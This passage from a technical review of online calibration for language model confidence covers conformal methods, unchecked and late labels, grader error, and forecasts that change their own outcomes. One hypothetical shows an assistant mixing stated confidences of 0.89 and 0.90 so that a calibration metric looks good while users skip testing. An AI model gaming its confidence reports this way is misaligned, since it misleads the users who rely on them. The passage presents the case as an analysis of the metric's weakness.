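*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels by using the model's own judgement of its answers. The method, SECL, asks the model whether an answer is true and compares the probability of "True" with the probabilities the model gives to alternative answers. If the result differs enough from the confidence the model wrote, SECL slightly changes the model's weights to bring the two closer. It uses the model's output probabilities to detect when the questions appear to have changed and, to save computation, updates the weights only for a while afterwards.

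On a stream of 2,000 questions from four different tests, SECL lowered the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78%. For Llama 3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050. But Hedna and colleagues chose these models because their true-or-false judgements were better calibrated than their written confidence, so the method may help other models less. They also chose the settings that did best in their experiments, which may overstate the improvement. The method doesn't use the correct answers, so it cannot detect a mistake that the model consistently judges to be true. No method can guarantee calibration for arbitrary outcomes without some information about those outcomes.

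### Guaranteeing coverage instead

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, controls how often a set of possible answers contains the right one, instead of providing calibrated probabilities. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it uses each outcome to adjust the threshold for including an answer in the set.

Suppose the target is to miss the right answer 10% of the time. Let α<sub>t</sub> be the miss rate the system aims for in round t, starting at 0.1, and let m<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the set misses and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.01, the update is

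$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+0.01\,(0.1-m_t)$$

Each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. If α falls below 0, the system includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so α rises again. α therefore never falls below −0.009. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses exceeds 10% of the rounds by at most (0.1 + 0.009)/0.01 = 10.9. In 1,000 rounds, the system can miss at most 110 times, whatever the outcomes are.

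This guarantee is much tighter than the calibration bounds because the system has only one running total to control, but it is much less informative. A system could meet the target by listing every possible answer 90% of the time and none the rest of the time. Even when the sets are small, the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds. Sets with a single answer could be right far less than 90% of the time, so the company could not safely use them to decide which checks to skip.

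## Which assumptions behind the bounds fail in deployment?

Most deployed systems break at least one assumption behind the online bounds. The guarantee on K(T) no longer holds if nobody checks the confident answers, or if people act on the stated confidence in ways that change the outcome. Late labels, grading errors and parallel copies of the system only raise the bound, though sometimes by enough to make it useless.

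### Answers that nobody checks

The theorems assume that the forecaster learns the outcome of every forecast, but companies use confidence reports partly to avoid checking every answer. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that audit patient records to answer questions such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. Each agent states its confidence, and an oversight policy either accepts the audit or sends it to a clinician. Meeting a 76% reliability target required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The researchers had a reference verdict for all 750 cases, but a hospital using such a system routinely would have none for the 60% to 70% of audits it accepted.

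A recalibration layer can go badly wrong if it is fitted only to reviewed answers. Suppose a system states 0.95 for 1,000 answers and 950 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Reviewers check only the answers that users question, which are 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 38 of the 950 right ones. Of these 68 answers, 56% are right, so a layer fitted to them as if they were typical will lower 0.95 to 0.56. The company with a cutoff of 0.9 would then pay 1,000 to check all the answers, when skipping the checks would have cost 500.

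If the company knew that users question 60% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones, it could correct the distortion by dividing the number of questioned answers of each kind by its rate, which gives 30/0.6 = 50 wrong answers and 38/0.04 = 950 right ones. But it can't learn those rates from the questioned answers alone.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the company checks only answers with a corrected confidence below 0.9, and the success rate of answers at 0.95 falls to 60%. Nobody checks these answers, so the layer keeps stating 0.95 and the company loses 4 per answer instead of the 1 that a check would cost. No algorithm can prevent this from the records, which are the same whether the success rate is 95% or 60%.

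The repair is to check some answers at random. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, analyse a lender that can see whether people repay only if it lends to them. With a small probability γ, their algorithm replaces its usual forecast with one that is certain to reveal the outcome, such as a repayment probability high enough that the lender makes the loan. It learns only from those rounds and counts each one 1/γ times to stand in for the others.

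These replacement forecasts add an error of up to about γT, and the scarcity of labels adds an error of order √T/γ. The two errors are equal when γ = T<sup>−1/4</sup>, and their total is then of order T<sup>3/4</sup>, up to logarithmic factors. For a million forecasts and a constant of 1, γ is about 3% and the average error is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 when every outcome is visible. The result bounds the multicalibration error for a chosen list of tests, not K(T), and it holds only if the outcome is settled before the forecaster chooses its probabilities.

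The company can do this more simply by checking a random 3% of its confident answers, without changing what the system states. That costs 0.03 per answer. If the company sends 1,000 such answers a day and their success rate falls from 95% to 60%, it will find about 12 errors a day instead of one or two.

Random checks also matter when several models answer and only one answer gets a label. In Armstrong's selected-model test, where MARGIN's error rose to 0.465, all six correction methods did worse. Their ECEs rose by 0.19 to 0.40 when the benchmark changed from HumanEval to BigCodeBench. Armstrong points out that the system cannot refresh its estimates for models it seldom selects, but he did not test random checks as a remedy.

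Other researchers have adapted conformal methods to partial feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the system is shown the right answer only if that answer is in its set of possible answers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to teach a language model when to abstain. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the system receives each label with a fixed probability, much like the company's random checks. All three methods work against an adversary, but they control coverage or the error rate among the answers given. They do not calibrate stated probabilities.

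### Outcomes that arrive late

Farina and Perdomo also study a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease and learns the answer only at a follow-up visit. The doctor has to make forecasts for other patients in the meantime. If the outcome of forecast t arrives d<sub>t</sub> rounds later, the multicalibration error for a suitable family of tests is of order

$$\sqrt{T+\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t}$$

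With a constant of 1, a million forecasts and immediate outcomes (d<sub>t</sub> = 1), the bound is 0.0014 per forecast. If a system makes 1,000 forecasts a day and receives each outcome three days later, the delay is 3,000 rounds and the bound rises to 0.055. The guarantee disappears only if the total delay grows as fast as T², as it does when every outcome arrives at the end.

A forecaster can handle a fixed delay of d rounds by running d copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last forecast before making its next one. The T<sup>2/3</sup> bound on K(T) then grows by a factor of d<sup>1/3</sup>, because each copy makes only T/d forecasts. With a delay of 3,000 rounds, the bound on average error after a million forecasts rises from 0.010 to 0.144, which is too high for most purposes.

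Some outcomes, such as whether a conjecture is true, have no deadline by which they will be known. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied forecasts of computations that need too much computing power to run. They show that when the delay before learning an outcome has no upper limit, even an optimal forecaster's average regret may not go to zero. Their algorithm judges forecasters on a sparse selection of their forecasts and converges to the best possible predictions under certain conditions on the outcomes, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

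Late labels do more harm when the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose users report errors within a day, while an answer counts as right only after 30 days without a complaint. Every label available for the past month's answers will then be an error. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which presents a method for monitoring a system's misses, proves that its guarantee still holds with late labels if the delays are independent of the outcomes. Farina and Perdomo's bound does not need this condition, since their adversary may choose the delays too. The company could wait the full 30 days before using any label, including the early error reports. This would remove the bias, and the only drawback would be a longer delay.

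### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The theorems allow past forecasts to influence an outcome, but the current forecast must stay hidden until the outcome is settled. This assumption holds when someone asks for a historical date, because the answer is right or wrong regardless of the confidence shown, but it fails when the confidence changes what people do and so affects the outcome.

Suppose a coding assistant states the probability that a program will work. If it states at least 0.9, the user runs the program untested, and the program works 60% of the time. If it states a lower probability, the user tests and repairs the program first, and the program works 95% of the time. So any stated probability below 0.9 is more than 0.05 too low, and any other is at least 0.3 too high. The average calibration error cannot fall below 0.05, even if the forecaster knows how the user will respond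 and how often the program will work in each case, and randomizes its forecasts.

The smooth calibration error is a looser measure, and a deterministic forecaster can keep it low even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, as Foster and Hart prove in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018). In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, they compare this to a zero-sum game, in which an optimal fixed strategy stays optimal even when the opponent knows it. The bound of 2√T + 1 on the distance to calibration also holds against such an opponent, because it applies to every sequence of outcomes.

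Looser measures do not protect users with sharp cutoffs, such as the coding assistant's user, who tests programs when the stated confidence is 0.89 but not when it is 0.90. The assistant could keep its smooth error low by stating 0.89 five times out of six and 0.90 otherwise. If 95% of the programs work at 0.89 and 60% work at 0.90, the errors cancel, and the overall success rate of 89.2% matches the average forecast. But one program in six goes untested, and 95% would have worked if the assistant had always stated 0.89.

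*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that when forecasts influence outcomes, forecasts that pass calibration tests can be the worst available. A forecaster can always find forecasts that pass a given list of multicalibration tests, to within an error of order 1/√n after n cases. If the forecasts can influence the outcomes in any way at all, this requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast. In the paper's example, stating p makes the event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. A forecaster that alternates at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes all continuous tests almost perfectly, but its mean squared error is about 0.25. Always stating 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time and give a mean squared error of 0.01.

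The problem with Perdomo's calibrated forecasts is hard to notice because no rule in the comparison class has a lower squared error on the data they produce. A developer who compared the forecaster with alternatives on past records would see no reason to change it, since those records don't show what would have happened under other forecasts.

The same problem occurs in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they do not get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better.

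Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that when everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of these patients and 40% of the others survived for six months. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 25%. In an audit, the model would seem to have become better at telling patients apart, because its AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.73. Its forecast of 0.40 for the second group is now too high. An online layer would restore calibration by lowering the forecast to 0.25, but the patients would still be worse off.

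A calibration error after deployment can also be a good sign. If a model correctly identifies high-risk patients and doctors then save them, its forecasts will look too pessimistic. For a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, and so was useless for deciding on treatment.

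To choose well, a system has to predict the outcome of each possible forecast or action. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) call the two competing goals forecasting (matching the outcome) and steering (improving it). Their method learns the probability of the outcome for each combination of case and decision, accurately enough that users with different goals can each choose their best decision. The coding assistant would learn that a program works 60% of the time after a high forecast and 95% after a low one.

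The method needs data from randomized decisions. To collect it, the assistant would have to show users high or low confidence at random for a while, which would mislead some of them. Kim and Perdomo also assume that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not which cases arrive. This assumption fails if users stop bringing difficult programs to an assistant that keeps expressing doubt. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses the prior question of how to detect through intervention whether forecasts influence outcomes at all.

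### Outcomes that are not plainly right or wrong

In the theorems, each outcome is 1 or 0 and the forecaster sees it without error. In practice, another language model often grades the answers. Suppose it marks a fraction a of right answers as wrong and a fraction b of wrong answers as right. If the true success rate is p, the grader reports

$$p(1-a)+(1-p)b$$

If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers (a = 0.1) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.2), a true success rate of 95% is measured as 86.5%, and one of 30% as 41%. A perfectly calibrated system would therefore seem overconfident on questions where its true success rate is above about 67%, and underconfident where it is below. An online layer fitted to these grades would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.865. The company would then check all the answers whose confidence was lowered this way, although skipping the checks would be cheaper.

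Grading errors weaken the guarantee but don't void it. Each wrong grade changes K(T) by at most 1, so the true error is at most the measured error plus the number of wrong grades. If 5% of the grades are wrong, the bound on the average error rises by 0.05, and more labels from the same grader won't reduce that increase.

The developer can estimate a and b by having people check a sample of the grades, and then recover the true rate as (observed rate − b)/(1 − a − b). In the example, this correction magnifies sampling noise by a factor of 1/0.7, so the same precision requires about twice as many labels. The correction also assumes that a and b are the same for all answers. A grader from the same model family may make the same mistakes as the system, in which case b would be highest for the errors to which the system assigns the most confidence.

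Even an automated test can give a wrong or unclear result. Armstrong removed 4 of 148 BigCodeBench tasks because their reference solutions did not pass in his test setup, and he left out unresolved labels instead of counting them as failures. The result also depends on how strict the test is, since a program that passes a short list of tests can fail a longer one.

A confidence score for a long answer can refer to the individual claims or to the whole answer. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, a stated confidence of 0.95 is calibrated for the claims but much too high for the whole answer, which has only a 36% chance of being free of errors.

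One solution is to score an answer as a fraction, such as 0.95 when 19 of its 20 claims are true. The proof for the grid algorithm still works, because it only requires outcomes between 0 and 1. But a forecast of 0.95 then refers to the average share of true claims, which doesn't help someone who needs every claim to be true. Another solution is to split the answer into claims and forecast each one separately, but an answer with 20 claims then needs 20 labels instead of one. Doula and Mühlhäuser cite work that applies conformal prediction to individual claims and filters out the doubtful ones. They limited their own tests to questions with a fixed list of answers, because open-ended text would have made it hard to isolate the effect of a model's settings.

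Some questions have no definite answer. In Chatrath and colleagues' audits, an agent can answer "yes", "no" or "indeterminate", the last when data are missing or the medicine is ambiguous. Because "indeterminate" can be the correct answer, success is still scored 1 or 0, but someone has to decide which cases really are ambiguous. The audit framework also lets each workflow define success more strictly, for instance by requiring proper evidence as well as the right verdict. An agent whose stated confidence refers only to the verdict would then look overconfident.

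### Updated models and parallel copies

K(T) describes one record, but a company may replace its model several times while the record grows. The guarantee for a recalibration layer still holds, because the adversary could have produced the same change in outcomes, but it applies to the whole record rather than to each version. Suppose the old version assigns 0.9 confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 960 right, and the new version assigns 0.9 to another 1,000 and gets 840 right. The combined K(T) is 0, even though the new version is overconfident by 0.06.

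The company could start a new record with each version. If eight versions make equal numbers of forecasts, this doubles the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound, from 0.01 to 0.02 for a million forecasts in total. Or it could use Foster and Hart's 2018 procedure, which uses only a fixed number of recent rounds, so the old version's rounds eventually stop affecting the forecasts. The procedure keeps the smooth calibration error below a chosen level but doesn't reduce it to zero.

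Changing a model's settings also counts as an update, as Doula and Mühlhäuser's results for temperature and quantization showed. They also tested a method for when the current settings are unknown. It uses the model's output probabilities to identify plausible settings, then applies the most cautious threshold among them. To guarantee 90% coverage, it allows a 5% chance of missing the true settings and a 5% chance of missing the right answer. Because of this split, its prediction sets can be larger than if it simply used the most cautious threshold across all settings.

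Running many copies at once weakens the bound in a similar way. If 100 copies each keep their own record, the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound for a million forecasts rises from 0.01 to 0.046 per forecast. If they share a record, a copy may make its forecast while up to 99 others await outcomes, which creates a delay of about 100 rounds. Handling that delay by rotation gives the same 0.046. One advantage of separate records is that a low total error across them implies a low error for the combined record, but not the reverse.

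### Two numbers for one question

A randomized forecaster may tell one user 0.6 and another 0.7 for the same question at the same moment. This doesn't invalidate the calibration guarantee, but the random draw would determine whether a user with a cutoff of 0.65 acts, and two patients with identical records could receive different care.

Foster and Hart note that the draw can be confined to values as close as 29.99% and 30.01%. For K(T), this requires a very fine grid. With cells 0.0002 wide, the grid algorithm needs about 12.6 million labels to guarantee an average error of 0.02, compared with 422,000 when the grid can be chosen freely. Someone with a cutoff of exactly 30% would still receive inconsistent advice, because the draw can fall on either side of it.

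The system could instead store the first confidence it draws for a question and show it to everyone who asks. It should then count the question only once in its record. Otherwise, people who see the confidence and work out that the answer is wrong could raise the measured error by asking again.

Deterministic algorithms give everyone the same probability at any given moment, but they can guarantee calibration only under the looser measures. The probability may still change as outcomes arrive.

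### Single answers and rare events

Even when every assumption holds, a bound on total error guarantees nothing about the next answer. For a million forecasts, the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound is 10,000. A system could state 100% confidence for 10,000 answers, get every one wrong, and stay within the bound if the rest of its record was perfect. The grid algorithm would react after the first failure but could not have prevented it.

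Rare events barely affect K(T). Suppose a system gives each of its actions a probability of 0 of leaking private data, and 100 of a million actions do. K(T) is only 100, a hundredth of the T<sup>2/3</sup> bound, although the system warned of none of the leaks. Telling a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000 requires an average error below 0.0009, which takes about 1.4 billion forecasts under that bound.

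If cases are independent and the risk is constant, 30,000 cases without a leak show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000. These assumptions are hard to defend for events that depend on unusual users or deliberate attacks.

The bound on users' losses doesn't help much either, because it grows with the stakes. It also assumes that all T decisions are made, but a single serious accident may end the deployment first.

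In such cases, restricting what the system can do is safer than improving its probability estimates. A company can require human approval for every irreversible step, whatever confidence the agent states. Chatrath and colleagues' framework can also include a limit on the worst losses alongside its target for average reliability. Testing whether a system meets that limit still requires enough cases to include some of the rare failures.
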